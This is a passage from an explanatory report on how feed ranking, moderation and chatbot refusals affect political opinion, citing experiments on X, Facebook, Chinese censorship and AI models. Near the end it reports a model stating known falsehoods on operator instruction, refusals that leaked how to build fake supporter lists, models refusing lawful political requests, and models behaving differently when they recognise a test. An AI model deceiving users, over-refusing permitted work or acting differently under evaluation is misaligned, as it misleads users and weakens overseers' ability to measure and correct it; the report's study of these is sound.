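This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It is weaker evidence that those accounts keep opinions from shifting back, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off. The opinions may have lasted without reinforcement, just as some of a chatbot's effect on opinions lasts for months.

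The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences left the results much the same, but reweighting can't correct for traits nobody measured. People who chose to turn an algorithm off may also react differently when it comes back on.

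Outside researchers praised the design but warned against applying the result too widely. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in the US in 2023. In another country, the same system might favour the left. Other experts pointed out that a seven-week study can't measure the effects of years of use, and that this one provides no evidence about people who rarely use X.

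### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before the X study, the main evidence came from several experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The academics chose the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from CSMaP, a New York University research centre. Meta also could not censor the findings.

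In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. One hypothesis was that this would reduce polarisation on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, while those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. But the researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts from people's feeds, or showed them less content from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

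The X study casts doubt on the conclusion many people drew from this, that feed algorithms don't influence politics, but it does not contradict the experiment. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed, and leaving X's algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Switching an algorithm off could fail to reveal an influence that began years earlier.

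Several other differences might matter:

- **The platform.** A chronological feed contained more political content than the algorithmic one on Facebook and Instagram, but slightly less on X. "Switching off the algorithm" was therefore not the same treatment, and an algorithm that reduces politics may have less influence on political opinions.
- **The questions.** Gauthier and colleagues asked about news events and policy priorities, which may shift more easily than polarisation. This can't explain everything, because the same answers did not move when X users switched the algorithm off.
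- **The moment.** Opinions may be harder to change in the last weeks of a presidential campaign than in a summer without an election.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to switch on Facebook's algorithm for people who had never used it. That would be difficult because nearly all Facebook users already have the algorithm switched on.

The most serious criticism of the Facebook study concerns its control group. In early November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, which it called "break glass" measures, to demote untrustworthy news about the election. The original paper did not mention them. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported. For part of the study, the control group was therefore using an algorithm that demoted untrustworthy news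 more than usual. *Science*, which had published the paper, later ran an editorial acknowledging that this might have affected the study's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

The criticism most weakens the finding that people see more untrustworthy content without the algorithm. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because switching off X's algorithm in 2023 produced the same null result without any known emergency measures. But Facebook's usual algorithm might have had a stronger effect than the one the experiment tested. The X study has a similar weakness, because X can change its algorithm at any time and independent researchers may never find out.

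Experiments in which people leave a platform have found somewhat larger effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, deactivating Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election seemed to reduce votes for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The larger effects fit the idea that followed accounts sustain an influence, since people who leave lose those accounts as well as the algorithm. But leaving also frees up time and removes a source of news, so it is a much broader treatment than changing the feed.

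### Moving hostile posts up or down

Polarisation changed when researchers altered the ranking of particular posts, but not when they switched whole algorithms on or off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reported a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X.

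The team's browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model checked the political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts people normally saw.

The researchers measured people's normal experience for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension changed the feed in two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feed. In the other, with 529, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The control group in each experiment kept its usual feed.

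Participants then rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals almost reach zero, but chance would rarely produce effects of similar size in two separate experiments, each in the direction the researchers had predicted. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been trying to give the expected answer.

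The changes in opinion were much closer in size than the changes in exposure. The extension pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day but added only 11. Adding a few posts may therefore influence people more than removing a similar number. The added posts supported the participant's own political side, which may have made them more effective.

People also felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale just after seeing fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier just after seeing more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. The thermometer ratings still differed then, but the survey took place immediately after the experiment, so nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

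Piccardi and colleagues think X's algorithm probably already amplifies hostile posts, because it rewards engagement and political posts get more of it. Their data support only part of this argument. Hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement might show people more politics without making the politics more hostile. The experiment establishes that the ranking of hostile political posts can affect how people feel about the other party, but not that X's algorithm makes them feel worse. Switching the algorithm on in 2023 had no detectable effect on polarisation.

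### Five alternative feeds over six months

A much larger experiment tested whether better rankings could reduce polarisation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used an extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They invited other researchers to propose algorithms and chose three of the entries, then added two of their own. A computer assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group:

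- The first moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced some political posts with ones that broke stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
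- The fifth inserted news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 degrees, as people felt slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year in the US over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of the trend.

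The effect is small enough that chance is a real concern. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and if the algorithms had no effect on any of them, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

However, the estimates for all five algorithms pointed toward less polarisation. Two were significant on their own, for the algorithm that moved insults lower in the feed (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The finding also agrees with the earlier experiment on X. The effect is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

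Six months of feed changes in Stray's study had no larger effect than one week of changes in the earlier study by Piccardi's team. The two results are not quite comparable, because the earlier study measured only warmth toward the other party, while Stray's figure is the gap between the parties. Piccardi's team also told participants to use X only on a computer, whereas Stray's participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones. A platform that changed everyone's feed on every device might have a larger effect. It might also change what journalists and politicians choose to post, which researchers cannot test with an extension.

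Participants using the alternative feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a less polarising feed does not necessarily reduce the use of a platform. The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Even the feed that added news did not improve participants' knowledge of the news, so it isn't clear how that feed reduced polarisation.

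### Earlier experiments with search results

The concern that ranking could sway voters began with search engines. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. Participants researched candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favouring one of them at the top. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, often without their noticing. The 20% is a relative increase in the number of people who backed the favoured candidate. If 100 out of 200 people supported her before the search, a 20% increase would bring her to 120, a gain of 10 percentage points.

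The same researchers and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and found a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. But most of the original experiments had Americans read about an Australian election, so participants knew almost nothing else about the candidates. They also stated their choice immediately after reading. Those conditions are closer to looking up an obscure judicial race than to choosing a president. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during a real campaign.

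The experiments also don't show that a real search engine favours anyone. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which personalisation mostly shows people views they already hold.

Ranking may matter mainly because people read what is at the top, whether or not they trust it more. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to the lower half cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%, but did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Few participants mentioned position as a reason for their choices. If political feeds work the same way, a platform could influence a user's view of rent control by deciding which arguments they read,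 even if they judge each one on its merits.

### Whether an owner tuned the feed

A feed's rightward effect on opinions doesn't prove that its owner intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's original algorithmic feed, introduced in 2016, gave priority to right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the platform, now called X.

An audit with automated accounts found something similar in the weeks around the November 2022 midterms, before Twitter's new owner had made most of his changes. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) started 20 accounts by having each follow one Senate candidate, a Democrat for half of the accounts and a Republican for the rest. Each account then followed more people every day, either from Twitter's suggestions or from accounts that its existing contacts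 had retweeted. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left 18.

The accounts an automated user followed had the greatest influence on the political slant of its feed. The algorithm also shifted feeds slightly to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning users, and showed less election content to the left-leaning ones. The automated users never liked or replied to anything, so the results apply to people who only read their feeds. A real user's clicks might have increased or reduced the shift.

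Ordinary engagement ranking could produce such a tilt without anyone planning it if conservative posts drew more reactions, just as it can promote extreme articles (see the previous section). But a tilt that existed before Musk could also have grown under him, by design or not. These studies can't show whether it did, because they used different methods and covered different periods.

Gregor Wiedemann, the researcher quoted earlier by Leibniz-HBI, says that older versions of X's published code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and contained measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. He describes these as potential influences on the feed, and the evidence doesn't establish more than that. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release can label each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for statistics only. Nothing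 in the released code uses it to rank posts, though systems outside the release might.

One well-documented deliberate change favored paying users. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by users who had bought a blue checkmark, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Gauthier's team ran its experiment that year. If paying users leaned right at the time, the boost could have made the feed more conservative as a side effect of selling subscriptions. Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers no longer operate in the 2025 release, although the ranking model still receives each author's verification status.

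Proof of political tuning would have to come from inside the company or from a suspiciously timed change in the feed. It could be an instruction to engineers, a ranking weight that differed by party, or a jump in one side's reach on the day of an unannounced update. Researchers would still need an experiment to find out whether the tuning had changed anyone's opinion.

### X and TikTok since their latest changes

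X has replaced much of the system that these studies examined. The code for its new algorithm appeared on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's *X algorithm* describes a ranking model based on Grok, the company's language model. xAI says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most manual rules.

A preference like the paid boost of 2023 would therefore be harder to find in published code. Because of the change, the opinion shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured in 2023 may now be larger, smaller, or reversed.

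A related experiment suggests how feeds might change if platforms let language models choose posts by reading them. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had three models repeatedly pick ten posts from sets of 100, using 10,000 real posts from Twitter and X. The models favoured news and social issues, and longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. They over-represented authors on the left by 3.8 percentage points and those on the right by 2.6, and under-represented centrists by 4.9. The result may not apply to X, because these models judged the text, whereas X's system is designed to predict engagement. If it did, X's feed would favour both the left and the right over the centre, rather than favouring one party.

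Much less is known about TikTok. Its US business has new controlling owners, whom Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) describes as friends of Trump. The article, which is openly critical of the sale, reports that the Chinese company ByteDance keeps a 19.9% stake and that US users still have the same app. It contains no evidence about what the algorithm now promotes.

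The owners' politics are a reason to test the feed, but they can't replace a test. Researchers could compare the feeds of automated accounts with the same viewing habits in the US and in countries where ByteDance still controls the app. Differences would be hard to interpret, because local users and events also affect what is popular. Recordings of US accounts' feeds from before the sale would be a better baseline, if anyone made them.

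## Detecting the effect of removing or hiding content

Ruth's feed has slightly more posts in favour of rent control than against it. People in her city may be writing more of them, the ranking may favour them, or the platform may have hidden some of the opposing posts. She can't easily tell which, because she would need to see posts that her feed didn't show her.

### What a moderation system can do

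A platform can delete a post, label it, or leave it up but limit how many people see it. Users call it shadow banning when a platform limits a post's visibility without telling the author. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites research that distinguishes four forms. A ghost ban leaves a post visible only to its author. A search ban removes it from search results, and a search suggestion ban keeps it out of the suggestions that appear as someone types. Downtiering lowers its place in the ranking. A chatbot can do something similar by refusing to answer a question or leaving facts out of its answer.

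Software increasingly decides what to remove or hide as people post. Older systems searched for banned words, so they couldn't distinguish a post organising a protest from one condemning it. A trained classifier estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. A language model can judge a post against a written rule, so a platform could change what it removes by editing a sentence of the rule. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, quotes a 2025 report by China's internet regulator that credits companies with improving their models for recognising and blocking politically sensitive content.

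### Why selective removal is hard to see

Suppose people in Ruth's city write 50 posts in favour of rent control and 50 against it, and the platform hides 20% of the opposing posts:

apparent support = 50 / (50 + 40) ≈ 55.6%

Every post Ruth can see is real, and most of the opposing posts are still there. The distortion comes from the difference between the two sides' removal rates. If the platform had hidden 20% of the posts on each side, 40 of each would remain and support would still look like 50%.

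Even if Ruth knew that the true split was 50/50, she would need to read about 310 randomly chosen posts before a share of 55.6% was clearly more than chance. She doesn't know the true split, so reading more posts won't help. She needs a record of what people wrote before the platform removed anything.

### Recording posts before they disappear

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before censors had read them, and then checked repeatedly to see which were gone. They collected about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors deleted about 13% of posts overall, mostly within a day.

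Whether censors deleted a post depended mostly on the event it discussed. The team looked closely at three events linked to protest or unrest, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei. Censors deleted about 80% of the posts that took a side on these events, whether they supported the government or criticised it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of each kind. They also removed many posts about a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

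King and colleagues concluded that the censors were trying to prevent collective action, meaning people acting together without the government's direction, rather than to silence criticism. Other researchers disagree. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites the view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The disagreement may partly reflect different material, since King's team studied users' posts rather than news reports.

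The method also misses anything a website blocks before publication, as well as everything people are too afraid to write.

### Submitting matched posts

Researchers can avoid part of that problem by writing the posts themselves. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the team opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 original posts in 2013. The posts supported or criticised the government, and concerned either current protests and similar events or policies and scandals under discussion at the same time. The team randomly assigned the posts to accounts, so differences in removal could not come from the accounts' histories.

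Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no detectable difference. This is stronger evidence than the 2013 study provided because the researchers controlled what each post contained and could see what happened before publication.

Automated review held back 40% of submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. It was inaccurate and, if anything, held back slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it, probably because both kinds used the same sensitive words. Human censors then corrected many of its mistakes. A modern language model might make fewer mistakes, so these figures are a poor guide to how automated moderation performs now.

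Researchers could run the same test on Ruth's platform with pairs of posts for and against rent control, matched for length, tone and time of day. But the accounts would have to be new, and a platform may treat new accounts with more suspicion. The test also adds invented opinions to a real debate, so researchers should keep it small.

### Comparing reach

A post that a platform has pushed down its ranking is still online, so researchers have to measure how many people saw it and can compare the figures across platforms. Suppose a tenants' group puts the same posts on two platforms and normally gets 1,000 views on one and 500 on the other, but one week gets 400 and 490. If people had lost interest, both figures should have fallen sharply. Researchers can then check how many views a landlords' association got on the first platform. If its views also fell by 60%, the platform probably changed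 its ranking for everyone.

Researchers can also look for patterns in who is affected. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) collected data on millions of Twitter users and tested a model in which bans spread like an epidemic among people who interact. If banned users were clustered in this way, a random software fault would be an unlikely cause. Clustering wouldn't prove political bias, because people who break the same rule may also know one another.

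### When unequal removal is not bias

The most common mistake is to treat a difference in removal rates as proof of bias. Imagine 1,000 posts from tenants and 1,000 from landlords. In the first city, 100 of the tenants' posts and 50 of the landlords' posts are abusive. The classifier removes 80% of abusive posts and, by mistake, 1% of the others, whoever wrote them:

tenants' posts removed = 100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.01 = 89

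landlords' posts removed = 50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.01 ≈ 50

In another city, both sides write 50 abusive posts, but the classifier wrongly removes 5% of the tenants' acceptable posts:

tenants' posts removed = 50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.05 ≈ 88

The landlords still lose about 50. The totals are almost identical, but only the second classifier is biased. To tell the classifiers apart, researchers need reviewers to judge a random sample of posts without knowing which ones the platform removed. They can compare removal rates among posts that the reviewers consider equally bad. Reviewers should come from both sides of the issue, since people may disagree about what counts as abuse. Researchers also need to check the rule itself, because a classifier could apply a one-sided rule perfectly.

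The evidence from real platforms is mixed. *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) cites an audit of 25,000 Twitter accounts, which found that the platform had shadow banned 6.2% of them at least once in a year. The affected accounts included ones that behaved like bots or posted offensive material, which is consistent with rule enforcement, but the platform could still be biased in how it treats accounts that behave alike. *Censorship Chokepoints* also cites a report that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ-related hashtags in more than eight languages. Rule enforcement is a less convincing explanation there, because the restriction applied to a subject rather than to users' conduct.

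### How a biased system could look neutral

Equal removal rates don't prove fairness either. Chen and Zaman simulated a platform that tries to shift opinion only by hiding some users' posts from some of their followers. They sampled 30,000 users from each of two real Twitter networks, one from the 2016 US election and one from France's Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vest") protests. Each user's opinion was a number between 0 and 1, estimated from their tweets.

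The model assumes that a post influences a follower only if their opinions are within 0.1 of each other. The follower then moves a tiny part of the way toward the author:

change in opinion = 0.003 × (author's opinion − follower's opinion)

Someone at 0.50 who sees a post by someone at 0.58 moves by 0.00024. After 100 such posts, the total is about 0.02.

Each day for a simulated year, the platform restricted selected connections, with an average restriction of at most 5% across the network. When the goal was to raise the average opinion, that average ended up 9% higher in the US network and 12% higher in the French one than without restrictions. When the goal was to drive people apart, the variance, a measure of how spread out opinions are, was 40% higher in the US network and 60% higher in the French one. The platform could not push anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the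 network, because hiding posts does not introduce new opinions.

In the US simulation, the platform was trying to move people toward Trump, but at first it restricted slightly more Republicans than Democrats. In the French simulation, it moved opinion in favour of the protesters' supporters while restricting them at nearly three times the rate of their opponents. This happens because a mild supporter can make a strong supporter more moderate, so the platform hides the mild supporter's posts from the strong supporter but still shows them to opponents. An auditor who counted restricted accounts on each side would miss the steering, so Chen and Zaman recommend checking which way each hidden post would have moved the person who didn't see it.

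The simulations show that such a strategy is possible if people influence one another as the model assumes. They involved no real people, and they assume that the platform knows everyone's opinion and that nobody responds by posting less or following someone else. The size of the shifts is therefore not a forecast of what would happen on a real platform.

### Asking chatbots mirrored questions

Researchers can send a chatbot the same request twice, changing only the political side or the place. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, and only the city names and the word for the government differed. The table shows how often four Chinese and four US models refused the requests when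 asked in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain these gaps, because the requests were otherwise the same. But US models were also more likely to refuse when the setting was China, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a government caused it.

The Chinese models' refusals partly resemble the deletions that King's team found. The models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion, and they often refused to help organise support for the government too. But they also refused 42% of requests for criticism that involved no organising, and the human censors of 2011 would mostly have left such criticism online.

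Counting refusals can miss many answers that deflect a request instead of refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025, and measured refusals, false answers and incomplete answers. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the non-Chinese models between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Another described internet regulation without mentioning the system that blocks foreign websites.

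The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain all of it. Chinese rules require companies to restrict political content, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 AI services had completed the required registration by November 2025. Regulation is a plausible cause, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove it.

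An average refusal rate can hide which subjects a model avoids. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek's overall refusal rate in English was 2.5%, below GPT-4.1's 3.9%, but its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as political persecution in China.

Newer Chinese models vary widely in how they handle criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with different kinds of political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China, although the critical claims had appeared in mainstream reporting and human rights documents. For ten of the models, compliance dropped by less than 10 points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests critical of China (83%) than with harmless ones (70%). In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the Chinese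 model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights and described the evidence as extensive.

A refusal may also have a harmless cause. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that some answers counted as refusals came from models that didn't recognise a politician's name. Researchers should read a sample of refusals before calling them censorship.

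### Whether missing information changes beliefs

The best experiment on this question is Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), which gave a random subset of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship. Access alone had little effect. Nearly half of the students offered the tool never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

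Some students also received four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small rewards. Their reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. They kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended. They learned more about censored events, became more pessimistic about the economy and reported 21.3% less trust in the government. On a combined ranking of knowledge, attitudes and planned behaviour, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile.

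Censorship can therefore affect beliefs partly by leaving people unaware that they are missing anything worth reading. But the encouragement also directed students to particular Western outlets, so the experiment measured the effect of reading those outlets, not of removing a few posts from a debate that someone already follows. Its results would be a poor guide to how hiding 10 posts might affect Ruth.

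*Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) found that deletions on Weibo shortened discussions of sensitive topics and kept them from spreading beyond a core group of users, but it did not measure people's beliefs.

There is even less evidence for chatbots. Pan and Xu discuss how refusals and false answers might affect users, and expect people who know little about a subject to lose the most, but they tested only the models. Liu and colleagues did not study users' beliefs either. Researchers could randomly give people a complete answer, an answer missing an important fact, or a refusal, then test what they know and whether they look elsewhere. A refusal and an omission might have very different effects. Chen and Yang cite research showing that China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014 led many users to get tools for avoiding censorship and then visit other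 blocked sites. An obvious refusal might also make users curious, whereas an answer that leaves out a fact without saying so gives them no reason to search.

### How moderation protects people from manipulation

Removing posts can also correct a false impression. Suppose there are 50 real posts on each side of a debate about rent control, and someone uses fake accounts to add 40 in favour. Support looks like 90 out of 140, or 64.3%. If the platform removes the fake posts, Ruth sees the true 50% again. Removing scams, or organised harassment that drives one side out of a discussion, can have the same effect. Demoting posts can help too. In the experiment on X described earlier, people felt about two degrees warmer toward the opposing party after software moved hostile political posts down their feeds.

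Refusals can protect users in the same way. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories, and people's belief in them fell.

Mistakes reduce these benefits but don't necessarily cancel them. If the platform removes all 40 fake posts but also wrongly deletes 10 real ones on the same side, Ruth sees 40 supporting posts out of 90, or 44.4%. The deletions are unfair to the 10 people who lost their posts, but 44.4% is still closer to the true 50% than the 64.3% she would have seen without moderation.

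## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Removing fake accounts would help Ruth judge how popular rent control is, but it would do nothing about a landlords' association that runs a one-sided chatbot. Other safeguards work through the model, the platform, the user, or the rules that bind whoever controls the system.

### Accuracy rules and refusals

An accuracy requirement should stop a model from inventing evidence. When Costello and colleagues added one to GPT-4o's prompt, the model became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theories rose by about 5 points.

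An operator who wants to mislead people will leave the requirement out of the prompt, so the developer has to train the model to be accurate whatever the prompt says. This training works better in some models than in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests the company ran before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow system prompts that told it to state things it knew were false, if it judged the harm to be low. A model could easily judge a made-up figure about rents to be low-harm.

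Refusals should stop a model from helping with plainly deceptive work, such as a fake call about polling locations. Anthropic gave a model 300 harmful and 300 harmless election requests. Without a system prompt, it handled 99.67% of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations with a persistent user, it responded appropriately only 90% of the time. When one user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model kept declining but described in its refusals how someone could build such a list.

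Refusals can also block lawful political activity, as the mirrored tests of Chinese and US models showed. They offer little protection once a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to comply.

### How three developers test for manipulation

Testing a model before release should show its developer whether it needs stronger safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how useful such tests are when the risk is manipulation.

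Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold, called a critical capability level, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale by doing so. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company describes the threshold as exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially", so it has a lot of room to decide whether a model has reached it.

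Google DeepMind bases its tests on the nine human studies by Akbulut and colleagues. According to King, success in one subject did not predict success in another, so a model that does poorly at selling supplements could still be dangerous in finance. The company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people may be more vulnerable.

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework of 2023, with levels from low to critical. The company dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual shift in public opinion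 arguably does not meet the last criterion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this the big change he was "definitely not okay with", because he considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the framework's strengths. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral in Fortune (2025), describing it as a possible move toward treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

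Regulation led OpenAI to list harmful manipulation as a risk again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets risk tiers only for the other three. OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after release often works better than testing for it beforehand.

This argument has some merit. An influence operation depends on accounts, targets and persistence, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. In the eight-week basic income experiment, persuasion in a set conversation was also a poor predictor of persuasion in ordinary use. But monitoring detects a campaign only after it has started, and it is a weak check on a slant the company itself has chosen.

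Anthropic tests its models for manipulation before release. According to the company, a separate compliance framework covers manipulation, while the thresholds in its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, cover weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. The compliance framework has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 involves running a deceptive, targeted operation from start to finish.

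Anthropic ran this test on a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, and the model scored within the range for Tier 2. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Those are fair criticisms of the test, but the model could still have the capability. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. The same caution would have put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 2.

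Google and Anthropic are also measuring different things. A model could run thousands of fake accounts competently without changing anyone's mind, or be very persuasive in conversation but very bad at managing fake accounts. A developer that wants to rule out both dangers needs both tests.

Another problem with all such tests is that models increasingly recognise them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the November successor. In 43% of transcripts, the company's tools indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. If a model manipulates less when it suspects a test, its measured propensity to manipulate will be too low.

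### Feed choice and outside access

The simplest safeguard on a platform is to let people turn the algorithm off. The X experiment suggests that this may come too late for many users, who will probably keep following accounts the algorithm has already shown them. Offering the choice at sign-up, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow, would probably do more than a setting they find years later. Platforms could also rank hostile posts lower, which has had a small measured benefit, but they would need someone to define hostility.

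Access for researchers should reveal harms that users can't see. The paper on Facebook's feed left out Meta's emergency changes even though the company had cooperated, so researchers need a dated record of ranking changes as well as data on what people saw.

The EU's Digital Services Act turns much of this into law. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 17 requires them to tell users when they remove or demote a post, and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

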